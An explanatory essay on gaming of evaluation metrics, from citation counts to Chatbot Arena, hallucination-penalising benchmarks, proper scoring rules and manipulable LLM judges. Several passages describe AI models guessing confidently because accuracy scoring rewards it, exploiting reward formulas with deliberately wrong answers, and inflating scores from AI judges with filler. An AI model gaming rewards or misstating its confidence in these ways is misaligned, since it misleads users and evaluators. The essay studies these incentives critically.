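Two international agreements are meant to reduce the rewards for citations. Signatories of the 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) pledge not to use the impact factor to judge individual papers or scientists. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), founded in 2022, commit to relying mainly on expert judgement and using numbers to support it.

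The case for DORA is strongest for decisions about individuals, where the impact factor is least informative. A journal's average is a poor guide to any particular paper in it. Authors in *Cell Transplantation*, for example, got credit for citations that the editors had arranged. Dropping the impact factor from these decisions therefore loses little information and removes much of the reason for editors to coerce authors.

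CoARA gives up more information, because citation measures that adjust for the number of authors still predict awards, and a committee that gives them little weight must get that information elsewhere. Defenders of metrics argue that metrics are more objective than peer review. An outsider can check an h-index, but can't easily check whether a panel favoured its friends. A young scientist without influential supporters may do better under a formula. Experts also have interests of their own. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* cites a survey of 220 researchers at an American health institute in which 22.7 per cent had received reviews asking for unnecessary references to the reviewer's own work.

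Baccini and colleagues are sceptical for the opposite reason. Italy already combined several indicators with a committee's judgement, and scientists still appear to have gamed the numbers. Baccini and colleagues fear that numbers will come to dominate the decision whenever they are available. Committee members can look up a candidate on Google Scholar in seconds, regardless of any agreement their university has signed.

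## Chatbot Arena and the ranking of AI models by human votes

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. Scientists have a stake in citation rankings because they are ranked themselves, but Chatbot Arena largely avoids this problem because its voters are ordinary users who don't know whose model they are judging. AI companies could still raise their scores by tuning models to voters' tastes, or by testing many versions in private and publishing only the best score.

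Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was first run by a research organisation called LMSYS. It was later renamed LMArena and is now a company called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the voting works. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

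### From votes to scores

The Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each AI model i a positive strength π_i, and predicts that i will beat j with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

If a model's score is R = 400 log₁₀ π, this becomes the Elo formula for an expected score. A model with a 100-point lead therefore wins about 64 per cent of the time.

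The Arena started with Elo, which gives recent games more weight. It now uses the scores that best fit all the votes at once, which makes sense because a fixed version of an AI model doesn't improve. This method can compare two models through shared opponents even if no one has compared them directly, but only if a chain of battles connects all the models and voters judge them under similar conditions.

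### Why the votes were informative

Unlike a fixed benchmark, the Arena has no answer key to memorise, because users write their own questions. They can also judge tasks with no single right answer, such as drafting a letter. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founders' paper, analysed the variety of the prompts and the quality of the votes.

Voting on pairs also helps when users become harder to please, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* argues they have. A model that seemed impressive in 2023 might get a poor mark out of ten today, but in a battle the same voter judges both answers on the same day.

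But many of the questions users asked on the Arena were repeats or near-repeats. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 197,217 conversations that the Arena had sent to their own models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by about a fifth, and 7.3 per cent of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January. The Arena's users also had particular interests. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A developer who knew what these users asked and liked could prepare a model for them.

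### What voters reward

Voters can see at a glance that an answer is long and neatly laid out, but checking whether it is correct takes more work. In 2024 users wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that adjusting for answer length and the use of markdown, the code that produces headings, bold text and lists, changed the ranking.

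Tone may also affect votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed that recent models on the Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and they extended the adjustment to cover emojis and positive or negative tone. Flattering the user is one way to sound positive, but this measure doesn't distinguish flattery from a cheerful explanation.

Whether a longer, warmer answer counts as gaming depends on what the score is meant to measure. A layout that people prefer is a real improvement if the score is meant to measure what they like, but padding an answer is gaming if it is meant to measure the quality of the content. The raw score measures what people like, though readers often take it as a measure of how capable a model is.

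### Style control

The Arena's adjustment, called style control, adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model. With a single feature, such as length, the prediction becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j + \gamma s)/400}}$$

Here s is how much longer i's answer is than j's, and γ is how many points each unit of extra length is worth to voters. The regression estimates γ and the scores together, and it can separate them because the same model's answers vary in length.

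Suppose model A beats model B in 60 per cent of their battles, a lead of about 70 points. If A's longer answers account for 50 of those points in the regression, the style-controlled lead is 20 points. A would then be expected to win about 53 per cent of the time if the answers were equally long.

The adjusted score no longer shows which model people prefer in actual use. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers may care more about the 60 per cent than the 53, because its customers will see the long answers. LMSYS acknowledged that people's preferences depend partly on an answer's style. Style control gives up this information to show more about content, and goes further than Ball's credit scores, which give less weight to the most easily manipulated features but don't ignore them.

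The adjustment can also remove credit for some real quality. A hard question may need a long answer, and a model that gives one will win more often. Arena acknowledges that its analysis of tone is observational and that positive answers may tend to be better ones. The value of style also varies by task. In August 2025 Arena made plain Bradley–Terry the default for its web-search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

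In principle, style control removes the reward for padding an answer, but it adjusts only for the features it measures, so developers can still gain from others, such as humour or confidence. There is little sign that it changed developers' behaviour in its first months. Chen and colleagues saw models becoming more expressive after the adjustment for length and markdown was introduced. In April 2025, about seven months after LMSYS introduced style control, Meta advertised the unadjusted score of a model it had tuned for conversation. A better test would compare the length and tone of answers to the same prompts from successive models released before and after the change.

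### The two versions of Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", placing it second on the leaderboard. This version was different from the one people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it, below models that had been available for months, according to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

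| Version of Maverick | Rank on the Arena |
|---|---|
| Experimental, ordinary score | 2nd |
| Experimental, with style control | 5th |
| Released | 32nd |

The middle figure comes from The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Style control moved the experimental version down only three places, so length and formatting probably account for little of the 30-place gap. The tuning may have appealed to voters in ways that style control didn't measure, or it may have improved some answers.

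The Arena's rules didn't forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled this one "Experimental", as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. But the leaderboard didn't warn readers that the ranked model wasn't the one they could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that the public could judge the answers.

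The score of 1417 may have been a fair measure of how much voters liked the experimental model, but it was weak evidence of how much they would like the released one. Requiring companies to release the model they tested would have solved this problem, but style control wouldn't have.

### Private versions

Three weeks later, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which accused the Arena of favouring a few large companies. Several of the authors worked at Cohere, whose models appeared on the leaderboard. The paper combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

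Their best-known finding concerns private testing, in which a company could enter unreleased models under code names, see their scores, and then decide which to release. The Arena didn't publish the scores of the models that were held back. Singh and colleagues asked the anonymous models they encountered between January and March 2025 which company had made them, an approximate method because a model can give the wrong answer. They attributed 27 to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images, and none from academic laboratories.

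LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it. It added that large companies tested more models because they developed more, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of unequal advantage, because a small laboratory with one finished model can't choose the best of 27 even if the rules allow it.

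### How much of the gain is luck

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants and each gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Ignoring ties, each variant's win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Near 50 per cent, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 11. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring variant will therefore be rated about 22 points too high, on average, by luck.

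A 22-point lead means winning only about 53 per cent of battles, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. The scores of two identical models, each with a standard error of 11, would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that can publish the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from that noise.

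However, the variants a company tests usually differ, so choosing among them can find a model that voters really prefer. The next table separates this effect from luck for the best of 27 variants, again with a standard error of 11. The first column is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores.

| Spread of true scores | Expected real gain | Expected gain from luck | Total apparent gain |
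|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 10 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 29.7 |
| 20 | 35.0 | 10.6 | 45.6 |

A larger share of the apparent gain is real when the variants differ more. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. If the intervals they reported are 95 per cent intervals, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference as well as some luck.

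In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena complained that this figure depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It implies that the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is plausible if they differed as much as the two larger Cohere models. If so, most of the gain would be real, at least in the sense that voters preferred the chosen model. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how much Meta gained from testing them.

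LMArena estimated a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The same calculation gives about 14 points assuming no ties, and ties would lower that figure, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable. LMArena added that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a variant chosen on 1,000 votes receives 2,000 more, and the Arena pools them all, a 22-point bias shrinks to about 7. Counting only the new votes would remove the bias immediately.

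If a company picks the variant with the most appealing style, the variant's advantage will last however many people vote, because voters really do prefer it. LMArena argued that helping companies find their best model is good, which is true to the extent that Arena voters want what other users want.

### Unequal access to data

A company that runs its own model for the Arena also collects real users' questions, because it sees every prompt sent to that model. Testing private variants brings it more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34 per cent of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3 per cent for a model from Reka, a smaller company.

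LMArena said the paper put open models at only 8.8 per cent when the true figure was 40.9 per cent. The two sides largely used different definitions. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 per cent, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6 per cent. LMArena also explained that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience, but this gives more data to the companies that are already ahead.

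To measure how much Arena data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and used GPT-4o to judge its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training examples from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
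|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the training had fitted the model to the Arena without making it better in general. But training on real users' requests could make a model more useful without teaching it the facts that MMLU tests. A better comparison would use requests from people who had never visited the Arena.

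LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and fixed prompts, so the result didn't apply to the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6 per cent correlation with the Arena's. That correlation comes from models that developers hadn't tuned in this way, and it could weaken for models they had. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help with Arena-like questions, but not that they would double a model's win rate with human voters.

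Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89 per cent of open-source models, 87.8 per cent of open-weight ones and 80 per cent of proprietary ones. Retiring models can distort the scores if the prompts later change. For instance, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80 per cent to nearly 50 between April 2023 and January 2025, so a retired model that was good at Russian got little credit for it.

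In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. The researchers made the models' strengths differ sharply between the tasks, so the result proves that retirement can cause ranking errors but doesn't show how large they were on the real leaderboard.

### The rules in 2026

The Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals. It publishes a list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has marked a score as "preliminary" if the company tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has received enough new votes, but the rule doesn't specify how many. LMArena had originally promised the label only when a company tested more than 10 models in parallel, and had said it would stay until the model received 2,000 new votes.

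Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the Maverick problem. Arena lists only models that the public can use or that are due for release within two weeks. For an unreleased model, the company must confirm in writing that it will release the version Arena tested. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

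But companies can still test several variants, see the scores in private and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Publishing every score wouldn't stop a company from choosing its luckiest variant, but readers could see how many variants it had tried and adjust for that. It might also discourage companies from testing early prototypes on the Arena, which would deprive them of useful feedback.

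The Arena has also tried to protect its votes from manipulation and bias. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that users can work out which model wrote an anonymous answer and then vote for their favourite. In September 2025 the Arena began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026 it corrected for two biases in a new kind of battle that starts partway through an ordinary chat. Voters in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Correcting for an answer's position, unlike style control, removes no information that a reader would want.

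### A company that ranks its customers

The leaderboard has become a large business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million, eight months after it launched a paid evaluation service for AI companies and other businesses. By then people had cast more than 10 million votes. In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

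Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, as TechCrunch noted in *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Those companies benefit from generous rules on private testing, but they would have less reason to pay if the public stopped trusting the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues' complaints predate the paid service, so its revenue can't explain the unequal treatment they described. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of its work, but they still can't see the private tests.

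Since June 2026 it has also run Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks, such as writing and running programs. The ranking is based partly on what users and models do, for example whether a user downloads the finished file or complains. Two of its first measures rewarded models for recovering from mistakes but not for avoiding them. "Steerability" measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 would have scored 90 per cent, while one that made two and fixed one would have scored 50 per cent. A model that made no mistakes got no credit. The other measure, of how quickly models recovered from failed computer commands, had the same fault.

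Arena changed both measures in autumn 2026 so that getting things right the first time counts in a model's favour. The change made the measures more accurate and removed a possible reward for making small, easily fixed mistakes. The changelog has no report of any developer trying to exploit the old versions.

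## Right-or-wrong scoring and AI models that guess

Many AI benchmarks use an answer key instead of voters. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring rewards developers for building models that guess. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model.

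If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses will outscore one that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a graded scale, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

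A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher on accuracy but made almost three times as many errors as the newer one. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse their ranking.

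This comparison shows that accuracy can hide a large difference between models, but not that the scoring caused o4-mini to guess. Kalai and colleagues also trace hallucinations to pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a large body of text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. They argue that such errors survive later training because of benchmarks.

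### Charging for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering raises a model's expected score only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, by answering. At 60 per cent, it loses an average of 0.6 points.

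| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong quiz answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to state its threshold. A single model could then be the best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas with a hidden threshold, a model that answers more readily will do better under some penalties and one that abstains more often will do better under others. The researchers also want the main benchmarks to adopt the penalty, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when hundreds of ordinary accuracy tests reward guessing.

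### The case for right-or-wrong scoring

Examiners have debated for decades whether to penalise guessing. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that use or have used such penalties, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the SAT, the American college admissions test. The SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. A blind guess gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out one option could still expect to gain by guessing. The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped the deduction in 2016 to encourage students to give their best answer to every question.

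A penalty can also make a test less informative. Suppose two students take a test of 100 four-option questions that deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer. Each knows 60 answers and can narrow the other 40 down to two options. One student guesses on all 40, gets about half of them right and scores about 73. The other leaves them blank and scores 60. They know the same amount, so the 13-point gap reflects only their willingness to guess.

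Without a penalty, both students have reason to answer every question, and each can expect to score 80, though luck would typically separate their scores by about 4 points. This resembles the case in Frankel and Kartik's model where gaming loses no information because everyone does it equally. But a test without a penalty also adds luck to the scores of students who guess blindly, so which method is more reliable depends partly on how much test-takers differ in their willingness to guess.

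The two OpenAI models differed greatly in how often they answered. Because o4-mini answered nearly every question, its score of 24 per cent is a reasonable measure of how many facts it could produce. The newer model might have got some of its unanswered questions right if forced to answer. A researcher who wants to know how much a model has learned should therefore require an answer to every question. Guessing can also be useful when errors are easy to detect, as when a programmer can run a suggested repair and discard it if it fails.

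Penalties for wrong answers also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* puts that benchmark's inherent error rate at about 3 per cent. If a perfect model is marked wrong on 3 per cent of questions, it scores 97 out of 100 under right-or-wrong scoring but only 70 with a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer.

Guessing in an exam does little harm once the exam is over. Kalai and colleagues point out that, outside school, people learn the value of admitting uncertainty. But developers train language models to do well on tests, and the models then guess in much the same way when they answer users' questions.

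### Scoring stated probabilities

Test designers can avoid choosing a threshold by asking for a probability and using a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

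If an event has a probability p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Aldous (2019) derives this formula in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the forecaster's own error. The next table uses an event with a 70 per cent probability to show why the squaring matters.

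| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is best at the honest forecast of 70 per cent. Without squaring, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards knowledge. If a set of events happens 70 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always says 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21. A forecaster who can tell which half of the events have a 90 per cent chance and which half have a 50 per cent chance, and reports those chances, has an expected score of 0.17. Neither can improve their expected score by exaggerating. The score therefore favours the better-informed forecaster and encourages honest forecasts, as long as forecasters care only about their own expected scores.

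There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and they penalise mistakes differently. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that the Brier score penalises an error of a given size equally at any probability. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is harshest near 0 and 100 per cent. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

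The choice of proper scoring rule affects AI models even though every such rule rewards honesty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained with five of these rules on questions about news events. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The model trained on the log score stated probabilities that most closely matched how often events happened.

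### Training models to state their confidence

A proper scoring rule can't simply replace right-or-wrong scoring when a model chooses its own answer. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of zero and get a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by combining the two scores into a single reward for training:

$$\text{reward} = c - (q-c)^2$$

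Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If a model has a probability p of being right and states p as its confidence, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.49 on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns 0. The best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

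This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. If the log score replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would score −0.19 on average (0.5 − 0.69). The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitable version of the reward exists for any proper rule whose penalties have a limit.

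Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to the penalties for guessing. Those penalties can be rescaled so that a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is exactly half of their reward.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so 0 is ideal.

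| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while giving up less than one percentage point of accuracy. The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on the other tests, but not on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose sharply. The worse calibration is more direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument than the comparison of the two OpenAI models.

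When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 without such reasoning.

The results for mathematics were similar, with accuracy of 72.7 per cent and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9 per cent and 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward. But a version that first learned from written examples of reasoning about uncertainty was only 43.8 per cent accurate on unfamiliar subjects, compared with 52.5 per cent for the right-or-wrong reward. Even the best models remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions and sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

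### Contests with one winner

A proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty when only the best score wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening and another thinks it has a 90 per cent chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen. By reporting 95 per cent instead, the first forecaster would win if the event does happen. By that forecaster's own estimate, the exaggeration raises the chance of winning from 20 to 80 per cent, even though it worsens the expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18.

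Forecasters respond to this incentive. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to predict the results of the American college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, the places that won prizes.

The leader of a contest may have the opposite incentive. MacKay was ahead in a university contest to predict football results. For the last few games, he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He recommends collecting all the forecasts before the first game. This stops forecasters from changing strategy late, but they can still exaggerate from the start, as in the two-person example.

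Luck can also favour inaccurate forecasters who aren't trying to game the contest. Aldous considers 100 events that each have a 50 per cent chance. A perfect forecaster always scores 25. One who randomly says 40 or 60 per cent scores a worse 26 on average, but has about a 15 per cent chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a simulated contest with 300 people, some of them nearly perfect, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the best never won. The best contestants' forecasts were so similar that they got almost the same score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants were lucky.

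Aldous assumed that contestants made independent errors, which is unrealistic when they all read the same news. When he made even the best contestants less accurate, they did win more often than the others. But a contest with one winner can be a poor way to find the best forecaster, even if its scoring rule works well for comparing two people.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with a single prize can always make honesty strictly the best strategy only if it picks the winner partly at random. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is 50 per cent plus half the difference between their own score and the other's. In the example above, the first forecaster expects a 50.5 per cent chance of winning by honestly stating 80 per cent, and a 49.4 per cent chance by stating 95 per cent.

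This gives forecasters a reason to be honest again, but the winner is now chosen almost at random. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other incentive-compatible contest picks the more accurate forecaster more often. With many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance of choosing the best forecaster then approaches 100 per cent as the number of events grows.

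AI leaderboards can create the same problem, because developers and customers pay most attention to the model at the top. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of questions that all depend on who wins an election. A good forecaster would average over both results, but a model that bets everything on one candidate has a better chance of coming first. It is unclear whether current models make such bets. Testing them over several separate periods would make the strategy less likely to succeed.

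### Marking written answers

Summaries and reviews are harder to score because they aren't simply right or wrong. Researchers often ask a language model to judge them against a reference text written by a person. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested such judges for statistical alignment, which means their scores agree with human ratings, and strategic alignment, which means a writer can't raise the score without adding relevant information.

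They used seven sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. To test for manipulation, they added empty filler, rephrased the text or exaggerated its claims, and checked whether the score rose. They also removed or corrupted information and checked whether the score fell.

A new metric splits the reference into separate statements and uses a language model to judge whether the text being marked supports each one. It then subtracts the text's support for statements taken from an unrelated reference. A vague sentence that would fit almost any subject adds little to the score, because it tends to support both references equally.

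| Metric | Correlation with human ratings on four datasets | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Losses of information it missed (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 19 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 18 | 4 |
| Similar metric using whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0 | 15 |
| New metric using statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0 | 3 |

The AI judges agreed with people more but were much easier to manipulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as a judge but not as part of Xu and colleagues' metric, so the model itself was not the main problem.

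The perfect results on manipulation call for some caution, because a metric passes if its score doesn't rise significantly. A metric that barely responds to anything would pass too, and the whole-text metric did pass while missing 15 losses of information. The new metric's result is more convincing because that metric is sensitive to lost information. But Xu and colleagues tried a fixed list of manipulations, and a model trained to raise the score might find others.

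### Benchmarks that penalise errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. Models are told to answer only if they are confident. Of the 36 models tested, only three scored above zero on a scale from −100 to 100.

The penalty changed the ranking. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent, but answered about 49 per cent of the questions wrongly, for a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36 per cent correctly but made fewer errors and came first with 4.8. A model that refused every question would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of the scale. In practice, every model attempted at least 42 per cent of the questions.

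Scores have since improved a great deal. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, listed a top accuracy of 57 per cent and a lowest hallucination rate of 17 per cent. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't get right. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a harder set of questions, now lists a top accuracy of 79 per cent and a lowest hallucination rate of 4 per cent. The penalty may have encouraged developers to reduce guessing, but models also improved in other ways, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

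Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score but still guesses often. Its accuracy is 79 per cent and its score is 67, so it answers about 12 per cent of questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it fails to get right. With a penalty of 1, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above 50 per cent. If the penalty were 3, the same answers would score about 43, and a model with 60 per cent accuracy and a 4 per cent hallucination rate would overtake it with a score of 55. Claude Fable 5.2 might also answer fewer questions if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

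Ranking models by hallucination rate alone would reward them for refusing to answer. The third-lowest rate, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main scoreboards to include penalties, and there has been some movement in that direction. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Artificial Analysis replaced older tests that had become too easy with new ones, including AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis also runs a benchmark of 120 legal tasks, developed by the legal AI company Harvey, that gives no credit to work containing a serious hallucination. A model can therefore score better by leaving out a doubtful claim, but it still gains nothing by declining the whole task.

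## Coding benchmarks and how much of a test to reveal

The owner of a benchmark must decide how much of it to publish. If the tasks, the answers and every model's exact score are public, outsiders can check the marking and see what kinds of mistakes each model makes. But developers can use the same material to raise a model's score without improving the model. Penalties for wrong answers don't prevent this, because a model that has seen the answers can be confident and right.

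Developers have good reason to want high scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, argue that developers now largely define the state of the art through press releases and company blog posts, where they choose which benchmarks to highlight. From 2024 to early 2026, the usual choice for coding was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with public answers.

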